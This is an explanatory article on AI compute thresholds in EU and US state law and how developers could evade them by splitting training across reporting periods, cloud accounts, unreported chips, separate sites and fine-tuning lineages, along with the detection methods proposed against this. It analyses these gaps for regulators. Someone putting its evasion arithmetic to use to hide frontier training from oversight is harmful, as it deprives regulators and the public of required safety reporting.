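# Evading compute thresholds by splitting training across periods, chips and model lineages

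## What a compute threshold counts and what hardware records show

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as a number of arithmetic operations. Once training an AI model has taken more operations than the limit, duties apply to the model or its developer, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The European Union has applied such rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

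These rules apply to all the computation used to train a model. An outsider could check that total only from records that each cover a small part of it, such as a log for one chip, a bill for one cloud customer or a report for one quarter. Training at this scale occupies thousands of chips for months, and the developer may then pass the finished model to another company that trains it further. The total can therefore exceed a threshold while every record lies below it. A developer may arrange this deliberately by dividing or altering training jobs so that each stays below a reporting threshold, which is called compute structuring. It can also happen unintentionally, because models are ordinarily developed in stages.

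### Training compute and its two estimates

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations in this process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

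Nobody counts the operations one by one. One way to estimate them starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token goes through the model forwards, to produce a prediction, and then backwards, to work out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass at about four. That gives

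C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, P covers only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

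The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a small example, a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so anyone applying the formula has to know which format the developer used.

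Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

Who holds the inputs matters more for an outside check. Parameter and token counts come from the developer, who often treats them as trade secrets, whereas a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation, though they would have developers report both, since a wide gap between the two could point to an omission. The two estimates will still agree, however, if a developer leaves a whole stage of training out of both. The hardware estimate also covers everything the chips did, so it cannot separate the operations that went into one model or technique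 from those that went into another. This limitation matters a great deal for split training.

### Why regulators use it, and which thresholds apply

Compute appeals to regulators mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The estimate is possible because developers have to plan and pay for computing capacity in advance. Compute also roughly tracks capability, since more training compute has led fairly reliably to better predictions, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler defend compute on these grounds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. More efficient algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and where the thresholds should lie remains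 in dispute. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, itself includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is a good argument about developers who actually use less compute, but it does not apply to a developer who uses the full amount and has it recorded in parts, because splitting the records does not make the model less capable.

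People also disagree about whether to count the later stages of training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run on a broad body of data. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller or more specialised body of data. When they wrote, it typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of (one small robotics model aside). They also thought it impractical to measure again every time another company adapts a model. The first point is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training. Lawmakers have chosen to count the later stages. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*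 (2025) explains that the threshold in SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Counting every stage is more sensible if the later ones are growing, but it requires someone to add up the compute used in each.

The table gives the thresholds as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Status |
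|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Indicates a "general-purpose" model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities and so of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | "Frontier model": published safety information, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
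| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Broadly as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Broadly as in California, plus yearly outside audits for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is set in the EU AI Act itself, while the 10²³ figure comes from non-binding guidelines and is only indicative. A model above 10²³ must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and a model that can do only a narrow task falls outside the guidelines' criteria. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's FAQ, enforcement with fines began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

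An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not remove these duties. It postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems, added prohibited practices and simplified some requirements, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, says the regulation rolled back nothing already in force.

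In the United States, the 10²⁶ threshold first appeared in a federal executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but it remains in state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois, California and New York all use this figure and place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives the dates for California and New York. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years. As of September, Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

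### What attestation at launch proves

In the EU, the provider estimates a model's total training compute before the large training run begins. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the provider keeps monitoring its compute use for as long as the model is in development or on the market. A regulator who wants to check the total independently needs evidence from the hardware. The natural candidate is the chip record, a log of how much work one AI chip did and when.

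The company under scrutiny, or its supplier, holds the machine that produces such a log, so the regulator needs some reason to believe it. Part of that reason can come from attestation, a signed statement by hardware about the firmware and software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip that the owner cannot read. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, which would be different if a single bit had changed, and in many designs each layer of software then does the same for the next. The chip signs these fingerprints together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

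If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip started up with approved code. This evidence covers only the launch. Suppose two H100s start the same approved training program on the same morning. One runs a test for an hour and then sits idle, while the other works for three months on a model close to the threshold. Their launch statements differ only in the chip's identity and the random number, because each chip signed its statement before doing any of the work. The program's fingerprint does not depend on how long the program will run, how much data it will read, or whether it will start from scratch or from an already trained model.

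A second attestation, requested later, shows that approved code was running at that moment too, but not how much work the chip did in between. Attestation helps with counting only if the approved firmware keeps a tally of operations and signs it. The verifier then has grounds to trust the tally, as long as nobody has exploited a flaw in the approved code after launch. Each tally covers only one chip over one period.

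### Cumulative compute is a sum

The difficulty is easiest to see when written out. The cumulative compute of a model is

C = Σₘ Σₜ Σᵢ c(m, t, i)

where c(m, t, i) is the work that chip i did on model m during reporting period t. The sum runs over all the chips, over all the periods, and over the model together with whichever of its ancestors the law counts.

The European Commission's guidelines already cover a small part of this. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the hardware formula to each period in which the number stayed constant and adds the results. The provider can do this easily because it knows which chips worked on which model and when. But a single chip record gives the total for only one chip i and one period t, and a plain log of work done does not show which model m the work was for, because a chip multiplies numbers in the same way whichever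 model they belong to. To recover C, a regulator would have to collect every relevant record and then establish which model each of them served.

The threshold count includes the compute used to train a model's ancestors because developers can build new models from earlier ones. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are files of the model's weights that let training continue later. A checkpoint's owner can copy it, sell it, publish it or load it onto different chips in another country, and the weights contain no count of the operations that produced them. When a second company fine-tunes a model from a checkpoint, its hardware records begin at zero, although most of the computation behind the resulting model may have been done before the company received the checkpoint.

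In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, and the student can benefit from the teacher's training without any sign of it in the student's own chip records. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. A model lineage consists of a model and the earlier models whose weights or outputs were used to make it.

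### An example in three stages

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, on 60 trillion tokens. By the first formula, this takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer later trains the saved checkpoint on another 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company then obtains the model and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

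| Stage | Who trains | Compute (FLOP) | Total so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Developer | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training | Developer | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | Second company | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |

Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts every stage of training towards the final model, whoever carried it out. The developer stops 4% short of the threshold, at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company then trains the model further, using one eighth as much compute as the developer did, and brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The final model exceeds the threshold even though no single stage reaches it, and the second company may not know how much compute the developer used.

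The same split would not evade the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, since even the smallest stage exceeds it. But if each stage used a tenth of the compute, the three stages would stand in the same relation to the EU threshold as they now do to the American ones.

The margin here is only 8%, well inside the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, so a regulator with every record could still get the answer wrong. Estimation errors can go in either direction, and a second method may expose them, but leaving out the last two stages always lowers the figure, in this case by a third.

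At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 20,000 of them need about 105 days to complete the first stage's 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip performs 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than one part in 27,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold at this rate, so no single chip's record can show that a training run crossed it.

Even the 3.6 × 10²¹ figure assumes a log detailed enough to give the utilisation. Suppose the regulator knows only that 20,000 H100s ran for 105 days. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the first stage could have used between 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Collecting more detailed logs from every chip is also difficult. Erben and colleagues note that some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes individual logs unwieldy.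 They suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for the whole cluster. This is practical, but the developer would then do the adding up, and the regulator would again have to trust its total.

A single chip's record is also consistent with much smaller training runs. A chip that spent the same 105 days alone training a one-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens would log the same 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That model would fall well short of even the EU's lowest threshold, but the amount of work recorded would not distinguish its chip from one of the 20,000.

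## Training divided between reporting periods, accounts and cloud providers

A developer can divide a training run in time as easily as across chips, because training software resumes from the latest checkpoint after an interruption. Such interruptions are routine. Erben and colleagues note that chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and that these failures lowered the cluster's utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

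A resumed run can look to a cloud company like a new job with its own start time, end time and bill. Suppose the developer in the example above splits its first stage, 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 105 days, into three 35-day jobs. The records then show three jobs of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer gets essentially the same model. If it runs each job under a different account or at a different cloud company, only the developer has all three records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, regard this sequential splitting as the simplest and cheapest kind of compute structuring, because the training hardly changes.

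### Totals that reset

Suppose a regulator requires a report whenever a developer uses more than T operations in a reporting period, and the count resets each period. A developer that stays just below T each time can use almost n × T operations over n periods without filing a report. If the regulator also counts each account separately, a developer with m accounts can use almost m × n × T operations.

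How long a developer is prepared to spend training one model limits n. Erben and colleagues estimate that current runs last two to four months and cite the view that runs of more than a year are unlikely. Seferis and Fist allow for 18 months. With T at 10²⁶ and quarterly periods, a developer could leave almost 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP unreported over 18 months. With monthly periods, the figure is almost 1.8 × 10²⁷. More frequent reporting therefore leaves more room for splitting unless the regulator lowers T to match.

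A compute threshold that resets each reporting period limits a developer's average training speed, not its total compute. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in one quarter takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the output of 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A developer with a smaller cluster would never have to report, however long it trained.

A run can also straddle the boundary between two fixed periods. A 90-day run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP that starts halfway through a quarter shows up as about 9 × 10²⁵ in each of two quarters. A rolling window fixes this because the regulator checks the last three months every day, and so at some point sees the whole run. But older compute still drops out of the count, day by day rather than all at once, so a developer who trains slowly enough can stay below the limit indefinitely.

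A running total for each model includes the compute used in all earlier periods. To compare the three methods, suppose that the developer in the example runs the first stage from 1 January to 15 April and the further training from 1 August to 4 September. The second company does its reinforcement learning in November, and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Way of counting | Highest total (FLOP) | Passes the threshold? |
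|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarters | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Rolling six months | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Rolling twelve months, developer only | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Rolling twelve months, both companies | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes, in November |
| Running total for the model | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes, in November |

The twelve-month window works here only because everything happened within one calendar year. If the second company had waited until the following February, the window would already have dropped the first weeks of the original run, and its total would never have gone above 9.6 × 10²⁵. The running total would still have passed the threshold, but calculating it requires knowing that the second company started from the developer's checkpoint, while the window requires only the dates and amounts of work.

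The EU and California thresholds apply to running totals of training compute, so counts that reset each period are a problem only for an outsider who has to work from periodic bills and usage reports.

### The 2024 US proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft reporting rule for large training runs in the Federal Register (2024) to implement the executive order of October 2023. Companies above certain thresholds would have told the department every quarter what they planned for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The department would then have sent them questions about matters such as security and safety tests, with 30 days to reply. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven further quarters.

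The draft required companies to report quarterly on "any AI model training run" that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold applied to the whole run, so a five-month run's operations would have been counted together even though they fell in more than one quarter. The draft defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. This could be read broadly to cover the original training and everything that later started from its checkpoints, or narrowly to treat each of these as a separate run. The draft had no clause for adding separate runs together.

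The draft also required companies to report large computing clusters, meaning those with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The 20,000 H100s in the example would need almost five months, but their owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the speed threshold was too high to catch a run spread over several months.

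The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. The executive order behind it is no longer in force.

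### How banks treat split deposits

The word "structuring" comes from banking, and several works, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), draw the parallel. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. That threshold dates from 1970, and lawmakers from both parties were pressing the Treasury to raise it this summer (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). An obvious way to avoid the report is to deposit $9,000 at a time. To counter this, US law places one duty on the bank and another on the customer.

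Under the rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of its domestic branches count as a single bank. According to a 1987 notice to securities brokers, available from their self-regulatory body FINRA, knowledge includes what any employee knows and what the firm's existing systems could add up, and wilful blindness also counts. The duty to add up transactions applies only within one business day and one bank, so deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday do not trigger the report, and neither do deposits of $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day.

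The customer's duty closes this gap. Since 1986, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* has made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions* defines structuring to include transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, so the customer need not have passed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the splitting accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in twelve months. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, a change in 1994 removed the need to prove wilfulness. Prosecutors now have to show only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

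The bank's duty to add up a customer's deposits would work fairly well for compute. A cloud company can add up a customer's jobs in much the same way, although it would have to do so over months rather than a day.

Making it a crime to split training would add less than making it a crime to split bank deposits. Under a law that counts cumulative compute, dividing a run into ten pieces does not change the developer's obligations. An EU provider that passes 10²⁵ FLOP in ten pieces without notifying the European Commission has already broken its duty to notify, and the Commission can fine it. A separate offence would matter mainly where the rules count each run or period separately. Purpose would also be harder to prove, because developers often stop and resume training for ordinary reasons, whereas depositing $9,000 on ten days in a row looks suspicious.

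### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist work out how cloud companies could do this adding up. They build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records on large AI customers and help regulators to verify what those customers do. The argument needs five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host the training of the most advanced models.
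- For every job, these companies can record the hardware and time that the customer booked, the traffic between machines and to the outside, the energy used and how busy the chips were. They already collect most of this for billing and maintenance. They do not look at the customer's code or data.
- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body. Code numbers could stand in for customers' names.
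- Developers want a new model within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

The last assumption defines success as forcing an evader to take three years or more to train a large model in secret. Seferis and Fist consider that delay sufficient because by then other developers would have moved well ahead and regulators would have had time to react. They do not claim that monitoring could prevent secret training altogether.

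The cloud company first sorts jobs by comparing each one with three limits: total operations, speed in operations per second, and bandwidth, the rate at which machines exchange data. Training a very large model needs a lot of all three. A job above all three limits counts as "training", as does any job the customer declares as training. A job above one or two limits counts as "potentially training", and a job below all of them as "non-training". Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations at this stage, a hundredth of the American threshold, because small jobs may be parts of a large one.

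A second algorithm then takes one customer at a time and collects the jobs that could be training. For every interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last, it does the following:

1. It finds jobs that ran one after another, adds up their operations and divides by their combined duration to get an average speed.
2. It finds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and adds those up as well.
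3. It repeats the calculation for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

The algorithm marks the customer for inspection if any of these totals reaches the legal threshold or any of the speeds reaches the speed limit.

The speed test defeats sequential splitting because cutting a job into three equal pieces leaves each piece with a third of the operations and a third of the time, so the speed stays the same. In the example, the 20,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second whether the developer books them once for 105 days or three times for 35 days each. Pauses between jobs lower the average speed over the year, but they don't evade the test because the algorithm also checks intervals that contain only the busy stretches.

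Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it takes at least three to four years, but they give no figure. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model trained over three years, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, equivalent to 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. The cluster in the example runs more than seven times as fast, so the cloud company could flag it on the first day of the first job, long before any total came near the threshold. The Commerce Department's limit for clusters was about a hundred times higher, but it applied to peak speed rather than achieved speed.

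Parallel splitting is harder to rule out. Here several accounts or cloud companies each train a copy of the model on different data, and the copies exchange updates. In ordinary training, the copies exchange updates after practically every step, and each exchange is about as large as the model, so the traffic is easy to notice. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the traffic by a factor of about 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on a few dozen chips. They argue that at the frontier, even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be noticeable. They concede that their method fails if developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), however, concludes that new training methods have made parallel splitting significantly more feasible, and that cloud companies will struggle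 to detect it unless they share information.

A customer might also disguise training as some other kind of work. Seferis and Fist argue that the customer can do this only by adding other work to the training. The training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth, so the job stays above the limits.

### What the method depends on

Seferis and Fist ran no experiments and measured no error rates. Their conclusion rests on the five assumptions, so the "likely" in their title is fair. They also point out that the public data sets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. If the assumptions hold, the case against sequential splitting is strong, because it is based on arithmetic.

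As written, the algorithm takes a list of jobs that are running or that the customer has booked for the future, so it cannot connect a finished job with another that starts eight months later. To fix this, the cloud company would have to keep completed jobs on the list too. The time it keeps them would set the length of the window, which would have the same weakness as any other window. Keeping records for three years would match the paper's standard.

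False alarms seem to be the most serious practical problem. A limit equivalent to 2,600 H100s is very low by industry standards. Erben and colleagues mention a single cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, and Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000. A company that runs a popular chatbot may exceed the speed limit continuously without training anything, and the algorithm would mark it for inspection. The running total can also cause false alarms. A customer that trains a new, unrelated model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP every quarter reaches 10²⁶ in the fifth quarter, although none of its models comes close. The problem would get worse over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. To keep catching equally capable models, a regulator would have to lower the speed limit at the same rate, from 2,600 H100s to fewer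 than 300 after two years.

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous training run, and think these would be tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable, but a list of everyone who uses more than a few thousand chips is mostly a list of large customers, which a regulator could get from their bills. Regulators would still have to inspect those customers to identify any dangerous training runs, and the paper does not describe that inspection.

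A cloud company could shorten the list by using finer measurements to tell training from other work, but it would then lose the protection against disguise. The argument that disguise only adds activity holds for crude limits on quantity, not for a classifier that looks for patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) states that the defence against structuring fails if customers can pass training off as something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes reliable classification of customers' jobs as an open problem, partly because customers can split their work across accounts and providers.

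The method also depends on identifying the customer, because the algorithm adds up jobs under one customer identity. Cloud companies already hold names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, but these identify whoever opened the account, who may be acting for someone else. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules like those for banks, under which cloud companies would have to identify anyone with access to more than a certain amount of compute. These checks could also cover the customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the compute. The 2023 executive order included a basic version, limited to foreign customers who train highly capable models. Banks have done such checks for years, and in November the US Treasury proposed to spare them repeated checks on company owners, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer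 due diligence rules*.

Even perfect identity checks would not solve the problem in this example, because the second company really is a different customer, and it has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its cluster is small enough, it passes both the speed test and the test of total compute. The model crosses the threshold, but an algorithm that adds up compute by customer cannot detect this. The first developer would have failed the speed test much earlier, but an inspector who visited then would have found a model below the threshold.

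The remaining weakness is data sharing between providers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a company can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it can see all of them, but combining data from several companies is a significant challenge. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting only partly exists. They think the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure, but that cloud companies might start exchanging data voluntarily. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either to enforce its law abroad or to find partners. They therefore also consider a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for data to prove compliance. If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, the records are not independent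 evidence.

### Training without a clear end

The 18-month assumption depends on a developer gaining nothing until its model is finished, which may become less true. Erben and colleagues describe continuous training, in which a provider keeps updating an existing model instead of carrying out separate runs, so compute builds up gradually with no clear start or end. The provider can sell the model while training continues. Slow training then no longer means a late product, and forcing an evader to take three years achieves less than Seferis and Fist suppose.

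Continuous training also makes it harder to say when a provider should notify the regulator. For an ordinary run, Erben and colleagues recommend notifying when the provider commits its computing capacity, usually a few days to two weeks before training starts, because earlier estimates are unreliable and much of the compute may have been used if the provider waits longer. Continuous training has no such moment, so they suggest that the provider notify once it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period, though they leave the length of that period open. Where one company builds on another's model, notification would come when the original and added compute together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

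The length of the defined time affects when a provider notifies. Suppose a model has used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives another 5 × 10²³ each month. It reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ after a year, although no quarter contains more than 1.5 × 10²⁴. The provider notifies at the outset if the defined time is a year, but waits half a year if it is six months. Slow growth also makes the crossing date more sensitive to measurement error. At this pace, with the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, the model could actually have crossed the threshold at any time between the eighth month and the twenty-first.

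Under the Commission's guidelines, EU providers must keep counting compute throughout a model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before and after release. A new version therefore does not start a new count. Calling the result a new model does not reset the count either if training began from old weights, because the compute used to produce those weights is included. The provider must track the compute it expects to use as well as the compute it has used. If it has to notify the Commission, it gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it.

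The drawback of a count that never resets is that a modest model may eventually pass 10²⁵ FLOP if its provider keeps improving it for years, perhaps at a time when the leading models use a hundred times as much. Under the guidelines, the provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission considers the case.

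The Commission depends on the provider for this lifetime total. Cloud records can serve as a partial check, but Erben and colleagues point out that they give only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, since the customer may have used the same chips for other work. The records also cover only the chips that the cloud company operates.

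## Chips and sites outside the reporting scheme

Some developers train on their own chips, for which no outside cloud company has records. A regulator's total therefore includes only work done on chips whose records the regulator receives. The total still counts work that a developer moves between those chips, but omits any work moved to other chips.

### Which chips are missing

Older chips account for much of the gap in coverage. Automatic reporting schemes rely on chips with features such as the ability to prove where they are or to stop working when a licence runs out. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that current hardware lacks these features and that owners cannot add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Chips sold before such a scheme starts will therefore mostly stay outside it for as long as they run.

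If a rule sets a minimum cluster size, owners of smaller clusters do not have to report. The 2024 US draft would have exempted even the 20,000 H100s in the example. A regulator also has little power over chips in countries that do not take part, and smuggling adds to the number of chips there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, so the original seller may not know who ended up with them.

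Most proposals cover only specialised AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, excludes consumer graphics cards and leaves open whether anyone could use them for prohibited training.

### How the recorded total falls

If participating chips do a share p of the work on a model with cumulative compute C, the recorded total is p × C. In the example, C is 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

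| Share of the work on participating chips | Recorded total (FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 90% | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 75% | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 50% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 25% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | No |

The model's recorded compute drops below the threshold once about 7.4% of the work goes unrecorded. A larger model would require a larger unrecorded share, but a developer that controls that share can always make it large enough.

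More detailed logs from the participating chips do not reveal the use of chips outside the scheme. Suppose that 15,000 of the 20,000 H100s used in the first stage take part, and that each logs every operation without error. Together they log 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 105 days. Because each group of chips processes its own portion of the data, the logs would be exactly the same if the developer had used only those 15,000 chips and trained the model on 45 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion.

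Network records might show that the 15,000 chips exchanged data with machines outside the scheme. That would be a good reason to ask questions, although the amount of traffic does not show how much computing the other machines did. If the developer instead runs the whole first stage on non-participating chips and then moves the checkpoint, there may be no such traffic during the later stages. The records for those later stages add up to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the true figure.

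A regulator can't reliably correct for the missing chips by using an average, because it doesn't know what share of a particular model's training used participating chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those five companies reported everything and nobody else did, the regulator could divide each recorded total by 0.71. This would give the right figure for a developer that used participating chips for 71% of its training. For a developer that used them for 25%, the corrected figure would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still far too low. For one that used only participating chips, it would be about 40% too high.

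### Training across separate sites

Until recently, regulators could expect a large training run to take place in one large, visible building, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates about as large as the model after almost every step. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At 60 million tokens per step, the first stage has a million steps of about nine seconds each. Inside a data centre, thousands of fast links share the transfer. Over a home internet connection of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take almost an hour, so the run would take about a century.

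Newer methods reduce the number and size of the exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, and they can compress what they send. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, so a developer needs more chips than it would in a single data centre.

Companies have ordinary reasons to train across several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own fast network (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Training over slow connections is less advanced. The largest published run that Rahman found using the newer methods produced a model of about 73 billion parameters with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That run was far larger than the billion-parameter experiments that Seferis and Fist relied on when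 they argued that monitors would notice the traffic, but it used only about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

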